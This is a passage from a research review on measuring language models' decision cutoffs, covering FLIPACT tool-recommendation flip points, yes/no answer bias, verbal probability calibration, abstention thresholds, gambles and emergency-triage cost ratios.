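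The main counts exclude five of the 44 models because they reasoned before answering. Of the other 39, 27 had an estimable flip point, and 21 of those flip points were well determined. Eighteen of these 21 models were conservative, but only 16 had uncertainty intervals entirely above zero. Six models had estimable flip points outside the range, four above +3 and two below −3, so the exclusions don't create the conservative majority.

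### A step instead of a gradual rise

The typical model's answers don't look much like the curve. These are the median yes-rates of the 21 models:

| Score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median yes-rate | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The yes-rate jumps between −1 and 0 and is nearly flat on either side. The jump is significant in 19 of the 21 models, and no model's yes-rate is reliably higher at +3 than at +1. The answers depend on whether a tool helps or harms, not on how much. When Dong and colleagues predicted held-out answers, a step with one yes-rate on each side did about as well as the logistic curve, which was reliably better for only 3 of the 21 models.

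This changes what τ means, and not only in the 9 models whose yes-rate never reaches one half. The researchers found that τ follows a simple formula almost exactly:

τ ≈ −0.09 + 3.22 × c/d'

Here d' and c come from counting Yes to a helpful tool as a hit and Yes to a harmful one as a false alarm. Suppose two models change their answers at the same place on the scale and both say Yes to 15% of harmful tools, but the first says Yes to 45% of helpful tools and the second to 75%. The formula puts their flip points at +1.96 and +0.25. This wrongly suggests that the first model demands a much larger benefit before it recommends a tool, when it only says Yes less often to helpful tools.

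Dividing by d' also makes the flip point depend on sensitivity, meaning how well a model tells helpful tools from harmful ones. If two models have the same c of 0.5 but d' values of 0.8 and 1.6, their flip points are +1.9 and +0.9, and the second looks less conservative only because it is more sensitive. Within the Qwen3 family, τ falls from above +3 in the 4-billion-parameter model to +0.14 in the 32-billion one, and part of that fall comes from rising sensitivity. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only the sign of τ and how it ranks the models.

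Ignoring the size of the score is probably not a mistake in this test, because every action whose right answer is Yes brings the object exactly back to normal. A blanket for someone slightly cold scores +1 and a dehumidifier in a dangerously wet room scores +3, but each solves its problem completely, so a sensible person might call both equally wise. The score measures how much good an action does, not how doubtful it is that the action is right. In the rice example, by contrast, the borderline hours were harder to judge than the extremes.

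The doubtful cases in FLIPACT are the overshoots at zero, which the models accept about as often as helpful actions. Dong and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects the models' own boundary or a debatable rule about ice baths. The models do accept plainly pointless actions less often. The median yes-rate was 8% when the object was already in its normal state. It was 29% when the tool lacked the electricity, water or fuel it needs, compared with 66% for the same questions with the supply present.

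Other experiments show that models can respond to size when they can see it. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* used pairs of images whose difference the experimenters could set precisely, and reports that the log-odds of Qwen 2.5 7B's answer rose roughly linearly with that difference. The flip point could still be off centre. When the model had to say whether the upper or the lower circle was larger, the fitted curve gave the lower circle only a 12.5% chance of being chosen when the circles were equal.

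Numbers in the prompt have a similar effect. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure 5 to 15 tokens. The full-size GPT-5.6 changed its choice at the amount they count as perfectly risk-neutral, so it must have responded to more than whether the sure amount was positive. FLIPACT gives no numbers, so the model has to infer the size from an adverb and the name of a tool.

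A model that gives a flat row of answers may still represent the size internally. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations but not from their stated grades* (2026) describes a case where the information is present inside a model but missing from its answers. It concerns medical claims, so it only suggests where to look. The yes-or-no format can't be the whole explanation, because Dong and colleagues also tested JEV, a closed model that returns a probability instead of text, and its probabilities showed the same step. When they had it rate the effect of each action on an ordered verbal scale, its ratings tracked the size barely better.

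### Reluctance to act, or a liking for "No"?

In the standard question, "No" always means "don't use the tool", so a model biased toward the word "No" would look conservative even if it had no reluctance to act. The high split-half reliability of τ can't rule this out, because this bias would appear just as consistently in both halves.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) show in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* how misleading such reliability can be. They gave 56 models 29 personality and risk instruments, which differed in how many of their items were reversed. Agreeing with a reversed item indicates less of the trait, as with "I keep my cool" on an anxiety scale. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the average correlation between a model's answers to different items was 0.61, which a psychologist would normally take as evidence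 of a real trait. The correlation fell to about zero when half the items were reversed, because much of the consistency had come from a habit of answering towards one end of the scale.

To find out how much of τ comes from such a habit, Dong and colleagues reversed the question in three ways. They asked whether using the tool would be an unwise choice, whether the person should avoid it, and whether using it is a mistake. "No" now means "use the tool". They recoded the answers so that each curve again gave the probability of recommending the action, and then split the two flip points into a shared part and an opposing part:

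τ(standard) = τ_d + b

τ(reversed) = τ_d − b

The shared part, τ_d, is a cutoff on the evidence. The opposing part, b, is the answer-word preference, which is positive if the model favours "No". Averaging the two flip points gives τ_d, and half their difference gives b.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the standard flip point was +3.37 and the reversed one averaged −2.72. Their average is about +0.3, and half their difference is about 3.0. The model mostly answers "No" under both wordings, which makes it look very conservative under one and very permissive under the other.

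| Model | Standard τ | Reversed τ | Cutoff on the evidence, τ_d | Preference for "No", b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (2501) | +3.33 | +3.91 | +3.62 | −0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.37 | −2.72 | +0.32 | +3.04 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |

Of the 16 models tested, seven stayed conservative under all three reversed wordings, which asked whether using the tool was unwise, something to avoid or a mistake. They include Phi-4, Mistral-Small-24B and three Gemma models, all of which answered Yes to most of these questions, so their reluctance to act doesn't depend on the word "No". Four models, GLM-4-32B and three from the Qwen3.5 family, changed sign under all three wordings, so their apparent caution was mainly a preference for the word "No".

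The remaining five are less clear, so seven is the safer count of conservative models. Dong and colleagues count these five as conservative too because τ_d is positive for each, which brings their total to 12 of 16. But for two of the five, Qwen3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, none of the three reversed wordings gave a usable fit.

A model can also misread a reversed question. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that stand in for people in surveys, finds that shifts on reversed items are more consistent with misreading of the reversed or negated wording than with a general tendency to agree. In FLIPACT, a model that consistently took "unwise" for "wise" would recommend harmful actions more often than helpful ones after recoding, so its curve would slope downwards and fail the rule on estimable slopes. Occasional misreading is harder to detect and could still make τ_d and b harder to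 separate.

It is also unclear whether b reflects the word itself. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten frontier models about moral dilemmas and varied the polarity of the question, the order of the options and the answer labels. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, most of the bias came from the word and some from its position on the page. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased in an ordinary reversed-wording test, but with neutral labels such as A and B in place of yes and no, it showed a strong tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed (0.42 out of a maximum of 1). A yes-or-no question can't separate these causes, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmation. Averaging the two wordings cancels the effect of either, so τ_d is better supported than the name given to b.

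The same arithmetic suggests a different reading of an earlier study, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025). Braun asked five models, including the 2501 release of Mistral-Small-24B, questions about legal texts and concluded that in English they lean towards "no" whether that answer means agreement or disagreement.

| Question to Mistral-Small-24B (2501) | Times it chose the first option, of 3,394 |
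|---|---|
| Neutral, such as "Valid or void?" | 2,704 |
| "Do you agree" that it is the first option? (Yes) | 1,416 |
| "Do you disagree" that it is the first option? (No) | 734 |

A model that kept to its neutral judgements would have answered "No" to the question in the last row 2,704 times, but this model did so 734 times. On these counts, it moves away from the description that the question offers by answering "Yes, I disagree". That agrees with its FLIPACT result, where it rejected the tool under either wording and b was close to zero. Braun counts a small increase in "No" because it compares the 734 answers with the 690 times the model chose the second option in the neutral version.

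Current models do show a real lean towards "No". In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) applied the same kind of split to moral questions in six languages, using eight models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol. With plain questions, every combination of model and language favoured "no", by 11 percentage points on average. The size of the lean depended on the combination of model and language, so a correction measured in English might not work in Korean.

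### How stable is the flip point?

If we set aside the reversed wordings, rephrasing the question usually doesn't change the sign of τ. Dong and colleagues replaced "a wise choice" with five alternatives, such as asking whether the tool is appropriate or whether the model would recommend it. The flip point stayed positive in all 16 models under at least three of the phrasings, and in at least 15 models under every phrasing. The ranking of the models was also similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.96. The values of τ changed more. Asking whether using the tool "makes sense" lowered τ by a median of 0.87, while asking whether it is "the right tool" lowered it by 0.08.

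All of these were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may be steadier. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded their token gamble in 37 ways and compared the flip points after setting aside the most variable fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol's flip point did not move, while Claude Opus 5's spanned 0.86 tokens. But a gamble with explicit odds is an easy case, because a model can calculate the expected value each time.

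Size doesn't determine a model's flip point. The 2501 release of Mistral-Small-24B has a flip point of +2.18, while the later 2506 release, which is the same size, has one of −1.10. It's not obvious what changed between them. Dong and colleagues ran the reversed wordings only on the earlier release, so the later one may have a lower cutoff on the evidence or just a stronger bias toward answering "Yes".

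The exact figures also call for some caution. In the run with reversed wordings, the same standard question put the 2501 release at +3.33 instead of +2.18, more than one step higher on a scale that ends at +3. Letting models reason before answering lowered τ by about one unit in Qwen3-8B and three Qwen3.5 models, barely changed it in Granite-3.3-8B, and made Qwen3-32B slightly more conservative. Dong and colleagues also shifted the flip point deliberately, with little change in sensitivity, by adding a signal to a model's internal activations or training the model to imitate the altered version.

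The hardest test of τ is whether it predicts how ready a model is to act outside FLIPACT. Dong and colleagues compared 18 models on four other benchmarks in which models also decide whether to act. For each benchmark, they compared the FLIPACT slope with d' and the flip point with c, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Benchmark | What counts as acting | Slope against d' | τ against c |
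|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | calling a listed function | +0.70 | +0.51 |
| QuestBench | saying there is enough information to answer | +0.69 | −0.02 |
| When2Call | choosing a tool call over three other replies | +0.67 | −0.01 |
| When2Tool | saying that the task needs a tool | +0.02 | +0.19 |

Sensitivity carries over to three of the four benchmarks, but the flip point doesn't carry over consistently. For example, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini are both conservative on FLIPACT, at +2.91 and +1.85, but err in opposite directions on When2Call, with a c of +0.76 and −0.64. The flip point's one sizeable correlation, on BFCL, falls to +0.21 without the three models with the lowest flip points.

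With 18 models whose flip points mostly lie close together, a modest relationship would be easy to miss. The set of answers a model can choose from may also matter. On When2Call, many of the cases where a model should not call a tool are ones where it should ask the user for a missing detail. When JEV had only to judge whether a tool call was right, it acted far too readily, with a c of −1.15. When it could choose between calling the tool, asking a question and declining, it asked a question in most of those cases and its c moved to +0.02, so much of its apparent readiness to act came from not having the option to ask.

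## When the scenario states the probability outright

An experimenter who varies ice thickness or the hours food has sat on a counter still has to find out how risky the model thinks each level is. A prompt can instead state the probability: "There is a 2% chance that this footbridge will collapse and injure you. Is it safe to cross?" If the model accepts the stated probability, its cutoff is the probability at which its answer flips. By the break-even formula, a model that flips at 5% treats an injury as 19 times as bad as a needless detour.

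Stating the probability also means that only one number changes between levels, so an extra cue, such as a sour smell, can't appear only at the higher ones. Percentages mean the same thing in a scenario about a bridge as in one about a mushroom, unlike hours or centimetres. The scenario should still state the probability of the harm itself, because a 2% chance of collapse is not a 2% chance of injury. A model given only the chance of collapse has to infer the chance of injury, which depends on whether the bridge crosses a stream or a gorge.

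The flip point is the model's cutoff only if the model reads the stated probability correctly, adopts it as its own estimate and bases its decision on it. Small models often fail at one of these steps. Larger models do better, but the evidence on them comes mostly from simple gambles.

### From a number to a word

When a model answers "safe" to a 2% risk, it translates a number into a word. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how well nine models do this with seven phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Each prompt listed 100 probabilities, as if from a forecasting system, scattered around a central value between 5% and 95%. The model picked the phrase that best described the forecast. The forecasts covered floods, cancer, severe drug allergy, gambling, restaurants and sightings of the northern lights. The researchers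 ran each case ten times at each of ten temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is.

| Model | Consistency | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek R1-7B | 0.96 | 0.18 |

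Consistency is the share of pairs of identical queries that got the same phrase. Calibration, used here in an unusual sense, measures how often a stronger phrase went with a higher probability. The score is lower if the model used only some of the seven phrases. A model that used three phrases in perfect order would score 0.56, and one that used two phrases at random would score about 0.18. R1-7B also scored about 0.18 despite a consistency of 0.96, so high consistency doesn't guarantee good calibration.

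Phrases can be in the correct order without fitting the numbers, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared each choice with published probability ranges for the phrases. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and seven of the other models by 24 to 41. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood. Higher temperatures made most models less consistent but slightly improved their calibration, probably because more random sampling produced phrases they otherwise underused.

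The calibration score can't show whether the boundaries between phrases moved with the domain. A model could call floods "likely" from 55% upwards and good restaurants "likely" only from 75%, yet score equally well in both domains, because its phrases would be in the right order within each. Domain did affect the scores of most models, but in no common direction. Grouping the domains by how much was at stake revealed no pattern either.

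The results are clearer for GPT-5.4, which assigned one fixed phrase to each central value. The domain also made almost no difference to its scores, so its boundaries appear to have stayed the same. But the central values were 10 points apart, so a boundary could have shifted by several points without changing any answer.

That would make GPT-5.4 more consistent than people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. But a fixed boundary for "unlikely" doesn't imply one for "safe", because calling a 5% chance safe also involves judging how bad the event would be.

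In a further run, the researchers gave the models the central value directly, which is closer to the footbridge question. No model became more consistent or better calibrated, so working out the central value from 100 numbers had not been the main difficulty. The differences between domains did shrink, which is mildly encouraging for experimenters because the setting seems to influence the answer less when the number is explicit.

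Models were less sensitive to how firm a forecast was. When they were asked to describe its uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain", no model scored above 0.40, although GPT-5.4 reached 0.57 under a scoring method based on the spread of the probabilities. A flip point measured with "a 5% chance" may therefore be much the same whether the 5% comes from decades of records or a rough guess.

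Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested whether models translate consistently between numerical probabilities and words. They gave each of 19 models a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a new query what number that word stood for. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. For four smaller models, including Mistral-7B and GPT-5.4-nano, the average difference was 26 to 28 points, slightly worse than the roughly 25 points that always answering 50 would have produced. A flip point from one of those four would be weak evidence of its cutoff, because the model may not understand the probability scale well enough to use it.

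### "Slightly" and "somewhat"

Scenarios can avoid percentages by describing the danger in words, as FLIPACT does with adverbs such as "slightly" and "dangerously". But a model may not treat different adverbs as different amounts. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested ten such words by asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to have architects spend, for example, "slightly" or "drastically" more time on innovation. The model had to set the share of working time.

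| Word | Median share of time |
|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 0.50 |
| moderately | 0.45 |
| drastically, dramatically | 0.70 |

The other three words fell between 0.50 and 0.70. With the temperature at zero, each of the four weakest words produced exactly 0.50 in all 30 runs. The 0.50 is a share of time and not a probability, but four levels of a graded series may likewise look different to the experimenter and still produce the same response from the model.

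The meaning of the words also depended on the starting point. When the prompt said that innovation already took 75% of the time, all ten words produced 80%. When innovation started at 0%, the stronger words produced shares about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. When the prompt requested an exact number, the model always set it correctly. Tabach studied only one model and one task, and chose the order of the words without testing it on people.

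### A stated probability and a stated cutoff

Reading a probability correctly is easier for a model than acting on it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether models act correctly on a stated probability by putting both the probability and the cutoff in the prompt, so that a model only had to compare them.

The model must either answer a quiz question or abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and abstaining earns t points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, so a model should answer when p is greater than t. Moon calls a model compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct exceeds the threshold. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so Moon looks for behaviour that would rule compliance out. For example, a model whose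 beliefs stay fixed isn't compliant if it declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 but answers it at 0.9.

A separate test removes the need to guess at the model's beliefs. The model sees a question, its own earlier answer, and a statement that this answer has, say, a 70% chance of being correct. It then sees the scoring rule and chooses whether to give the answer or abstain. Moon used 50 questions, seven stated probabilities from 20% to 95%, and thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

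At stated probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, the right choice is to answer under the 50% threshold and abstain under the 90% one. At 20%, 40% and 95%, the right choice is the same under both thresholds. Moon's main measure is based on how much a model's probability of answering drops when the threshold rises from 50% to 90%. It is the average drop across the first four levels minus the average drop across the other three. The subtraction removes the effect of any general reluctance to answer that a stricter-sounding rule might cause. If a model's probability of answering falls from 0.70 to 0.60 in the first group and from 0.45 to 0.40 in the second, it scores 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

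The average score was 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.034 to 0.039. Before grading the results, Moon had decided that an upper bound below 0.10 would count as not applying the threshold.

The models were small versions of OLMo 3 (7B), OLMo 2 (7B), Tulu 3 (8B) and SmolLM3 (3B), each saved at three stages of training. Part of the low score comes from how gradually their answers change. OLMo 3 had the steepest curve of the group, but a model with that curve would score only 0.22 even if all its flip points were in the right places. The finished version of OLMo 3 scored 0.09, so its flip points must also be off.

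Moon therefore fitted a logistic curve at each threshold to find the flip point between abstaining and answering, which Moon calls the "effective threshold". These are the results for the finished versions of three of the models:

| Model | No rule | Rule: 50% | Rule: 75% | Rule: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 33% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 20% | 40% | 55% | 62% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1% | 11% | 7% | 5% |

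When the stated threshold rose by 40 points, the effective threshold rose by only 13 points in OLMo 3 and 22 in SmolLM3. Across all training stages of these two families, it rose by between 7 and 31 points. Under the 90% rule, which allows a 10% chance of error, OLMo 3 would usually give an answer with a stated 25% chance of being wrong.

Tulu 3's effective threshold fell as the stated threshold rose. These effective thresholds are all below 20%, the lowest probability Moon tested, so they depend on the shape of the fitted curve. OLMo 2's answers barely changed with the stated probability, so its effective thresholds have no useful meaning.

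The column without a rule shows results for the plain design, where the prompt gives a probability and leaves the cutoff to the model. OLMo 3's flip point of 33% suggests that by default it will offer an answer that is twice as likely to be wrong as right. However, 33% is its real cutoff only if the model based its decision on the stated probability.

### When the model has its own opinion

The answers in Moon's test came from the models themselves, and a model may assign its own probability to its answer being right. To measure this, Moon showed each model the question and answer in a new conversation, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true". Moon then used a regression to estimate how much weight the stated probability and the model's own probability each had in the decision. Moon's deference share is the weight on the stated probability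 divided by the sum of the two weights. A share of 1 means that only the stated probability counts, and 0.5 means that the two count equally.

The three versions of OLMo 3 had shares from 0.89 to 0.98, so they relied mostly on the stated number. The shares for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were between 0.42 and 0.55, so these models averaged the stated number with their own estimate.

This can move a flip point a long way. Suppose a model has a cutoff of 50% and gives equal weight, in log-odds, to the stated probability and its own estimate. If its own estimate that an answer is correct is 20%, the prompt has to state 80% before the model is as likely to answer as to abstain. If its own estimate is 90%, the prompt only has to state 10%. An experimenter who read the flip points as cutoffs would report 80% and 10% for a model whose cutoff was 50% in both cases.

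The second case resembles Tulu 3, which flipped at 11% under the 50% rule and was usually very confident in its answers. Under the 90% rule, however, the same calculation gives a flip point of 90%, and the actual one was 5%. Deference may explain why Tulu 3's flip point was so low, but not why it fell from 11% to 5%.

A model isn't necessarily making a mistake when it weighs the stated probability against its own belief. If a prompt says that an answer has an 80% chance of being correct and the model knows the answer is wrong, the prompt has given it no reason to trust the 80%. A person told that 40-centimetre ice has a 30% chance of breaking might reasonably suspect a typing error. The model's beliefs can also affect how it reads a probability word. Petridis and colleagues cite a study by Belem and others in which models took the same word to mean a higher probability when it accompanied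 a statement they believed. The effect was much larger in models than in people.

One way to keep a model's own opinion of an answer from affecting its choice is to remove the question and answer. Moon did this in an abstract version of the test, which told the model only that it was taking a quiz and had a candidate answer. The average score rose from 0.037 to 0.182. Tulu 3's versions improved most, from between 0.03 and 0.05 to between 0.30 and 0.51, which is consistent with their own opinions having lowered their scores. However, OLMo 3's scores also rose, to about 0.15, although it had already relied mostly on the stated probability, so something else about a real question must also lower scores. The exact figures for the abstract version are less reliable because it used only one prompt for each combination of probability and threshold.

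An abstract scenario also removes much of what the experimenter wants to study, because a model's cutoff for "an activity with a 5% chance of harm" may differ from its cutoff for thin ice. A better check keeps the scenario and varies the facts separately from the number. The experimenter could run one series with ice 8 centimetres thick and another with ice 40 centimetres thick, using the same stated chances of a fatal accident in both. If the model changes its answer at the same stated chance in each series, it is probably using the number instead of its own estimate. If it accepts a higher stated chance on the thicker ice, it is still using the thickness to judge the risk.

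### Do stronger models use the number?

Moon also tried eight other open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with 20 questions each. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, well above the main group. Within model families, larger models also seemed to score higher. OLMo 2 scored 0.01 at 7 billion parameters and 0.25 at 32 billion, while Qwen3 scored 0.15 at 8 billion and 0.46 at 14 billion. The average of 0.037 therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for larger models.

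Even so, models that scored well when given the probability didn't do as well when they had to judge their own chances. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90% in Moon's ordinary quiz, Qwen3-14B abstained on only 3.4% more of the questions and Phi-4 on 2.6% more. In the 12 main versions, one line telling the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain" had a far larger effect than any threshold, raising abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, were similarly rigid and almost never abstained, however large the stated penalty for a wrong answer. Those models also had to supply their own confidence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses that setting to compare the thresholds models are told to use with the thresholds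 their actions imply.

Gambles offer better evidence about how leading models treat a probability stated in the prompt. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a model chose between a sure amount and lotteries with various stated chances of winning. Under neutral prompting, it gave each chance a weight close to the stated probability. Mikaelson and colleagues kept the chance at 50% throughout and varied other features of the choice. Most of the leading models they tested switched abruptly between the gamble and the sure amount near the point where the sure amount equalled the gamble's average payoff, which is hard to do without using the stated odds.

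The flip point could still move while the probability stayed the same. These are the sure amounts at which four models were indifferent to a 50% chance of 20 tokens, depending on who would receive the tokens:

| Model | The model itself | A person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |

The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a flip point of 9.50 counts as risk-neutral. Three of the four models were more cautious when choosing on a person's behalf. GPT-5.6 Sol treated both recipients alike but became more cautious as the sums grew. It was risk-neutral when the average payoff was 10 dollars, but at 10 million dollars it accepted about 8% less than the average to avoid the gamble. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 10% less at 10 dollars and 24% less at 10 million.

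None of this shows that the models doubted the 50%. A person's money may deserve more care than a model's tokens, and the break-even formula allows the cutoff to change with the stakes. Claude Opus 5's explanations suggest that it understood the odds but based its choice on other considerations. In one scenario, it could make a guaranteed 14 decisions in 100 without human review, or gamble on an equal chance of 80 or 10. It correctly calculated that the gamble averaged 45, but chose the 14 because it did not think more independence was worth pursuing. It also took the scenario's mention of possible errors as a sign that the riskier arrangement was unreliable. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a model's explanation may not reflect how it decided, but an experimenter who treated this choice as a pure measure of risk tolerance would probably be wrong.

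A 50% chance in an invented game also doesn't conflict with anything a model learned in training. Moon's test creates such a conflict, but Moon didn't run it on any of the leading commercial models. Those models may follow a stated probability more closely than Tulu 3 did because they are better at following instructions. But they also contain far more information about ice, bridges and mushrooms, which could make them more likely to depart from a stated probability that doesn't fit the facts.

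## Emergency triage: the probability at which a model sends a patient to hospital

A model that discounts a stated probability relies partly on its own estimate. An experimenter can therefore leave the probability out of the scenario and ask the model for its estimate. Yamin and colleagues did this for emergency triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, after a consumer product produced an alarming result.

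OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and two days later Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it on 60 patient descriptions written by doctors (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each description had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex and sometimes added a remark from a friend or an obstacle to getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. For four of the descriptions, the doctors who set the right answers accepted only the emergency department. ChatGPT Health under-triaged these clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

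The model may have underestimated the danger, or it may have recognised the danger but applied too high a cutoff. Its explanations offer some support for both. In the asthma cases, they described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but added that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. This seems to fit a cutoff that was too high. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, the model called the condition "early" or "mild" and advised against hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that it confused the condition with ordinary high blood sugar, which would be an error in the estimate. However, the explanations may not reflect how the model decided.

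ChatGPT Health also over-triaged 83 of 128 cases that called only for monitoring at home, mostly by recommending a scheduled appointment, so its results don't fit a general reluctance to send people to a doctor. A scale with four answers has three boundaries, and a model can over-triage at one and under-triage at another. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, ran the same vignettes on OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians. It over-triaged 68% of the home cases, close to ChatGPT Health's 65%, but under-triaged only 12.5% of the emergencies. The two tools differ mainly at the boundary with the emergency department, and we can't tell from their verdicts alone whether they differ in their risk estimates or their cutoffs.

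### From two answers to a cost ratio

Yamin and colleagues give a model each vignette in two separate queries. In one, the patient asks how likely it is that they need emergency-level care now, and the model replies with a number between 0 and 1. In the other, the patient asks whether they should go to the emergency department now, and the model replies YES or NO.

The vignettes differ in disease, symptoms and much else, so they can't be graded by a single feature, but they can be ordered by the probability the model reports for each. In the frozen lake scenario, the verdicts showed the ice thickness at which a model changed its answer, but not the risk it estimated at that thickness. Here the horizontal axis is the model's own probability estimate, so the point where its answer changes is its risk cutoff, provided the model acts on the number it reports.

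To find the flip point, the researchers fit a logistic choice model, a standard tool in economics that Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, set out in full. It assumes that the judge tends to take the action with the lower expected cost, with some random variation. For a choice between two actions, it comes to

log-odds of referral = [p × C_miss − (1 − p) × C_false alarm] / β

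where p is the elicited probability and β is the size of the random variation. The first term in the brackets is the expected cost of not sending the patient to hospital, and the second is the expected cost of sending them. When the two are equal, the log-odds are zero and the model refers half of such patients. This happens at the break-even probability, p*, so the cost ratio, C_miss / C_false alarm, is (1 − p*) / p*.

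Suppose an imaginary model assesses 100 patients as follows:

| Elicited probability of an emergency | Patients | Sent to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1 |
| 10% | 20 | 4 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 16 |
| 35% | 20 | 19 |

On the best-fitting curve, the model has a 50% chance of sending the patient to hospital when the probability of an emergency is 20%. At that probability, the odds against an emergency are 4 to 1, so the model acts as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

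The fit also gives a slope of 16.6, which equals (C_miss + C_false alarm) / β, where β measures how erratic the model's choices are. If β is 1, the two costs are 13.3 and 3.3. If β is 2, they are 26.6 and 6.6, and the curve is exactly the same. We can therefore infer only the ratio of the costs from the choices.

High cost ratios are hard to measure precisely. Moving the cutoff from 2% to 1% raises the ratio from 49 to 99, while moving it from 51% to 50% raises it only from 0.96 to 1.

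### Good rankings and different defaults

Yamin and colleagues used Ramaswamy and colleagues' vignettes in two sets. The main set has 576 variants, including 64 clear emergencies. It leaves out 384 variants in which the doctors agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but disagreed on whether the patient should go to the emergency department. The expanded set of 1,248 variants includes those 384 as emergencies and adds textbook cases, for a total of 640 emergencies.

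The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash, each at three reasoning settings, for a total of 18 configurations. They used all 1,248 variants to recover the cutoffs. The calculation compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities, so it doesn't require knowing which patients really had emergencies.

The models ranked the patients well. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. A score of 0.5 matches guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models in the main comparison scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the main set. On the expanded set, which has many doubtful cases, the 18 configurations scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

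Their decisions differed more. ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of the emergencies in the main set and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. With no instructions about costs, the models from other families in the main comparison caught 94 to 100% of emergencies and unnecessarily referred 12 to 28% of the other patients. The recovered default cost ratios implied a moderate to strong priority on avoiding missed emergencies, and they varied with both the model and the reasoning setting. A clinic that changed only the reasoning setting could therefore change its referral policy without meaning to.

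To check the method, the researchers measured how often a model's decision matched the rule "refer if the elicited probability is above the recovered cutoff". The two generally matched 80 to 100% of the time. High agreement is weaker evidence for the method when a model gives nearly every patient the same answer, because a model that refers 90% of patients at random would still agree 90% of the time with a rule that refers them all.

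The number of variants also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 64 emergencies in the main set are 16 versions of each of four vignettes, which cover only two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. Yamin and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling individual cases. Resampling whole vignettes, as Dong and colleagues did with situations in FLIPACT, would probably give wider intervals.

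### Was ChatGPT Health's cutoff too high?

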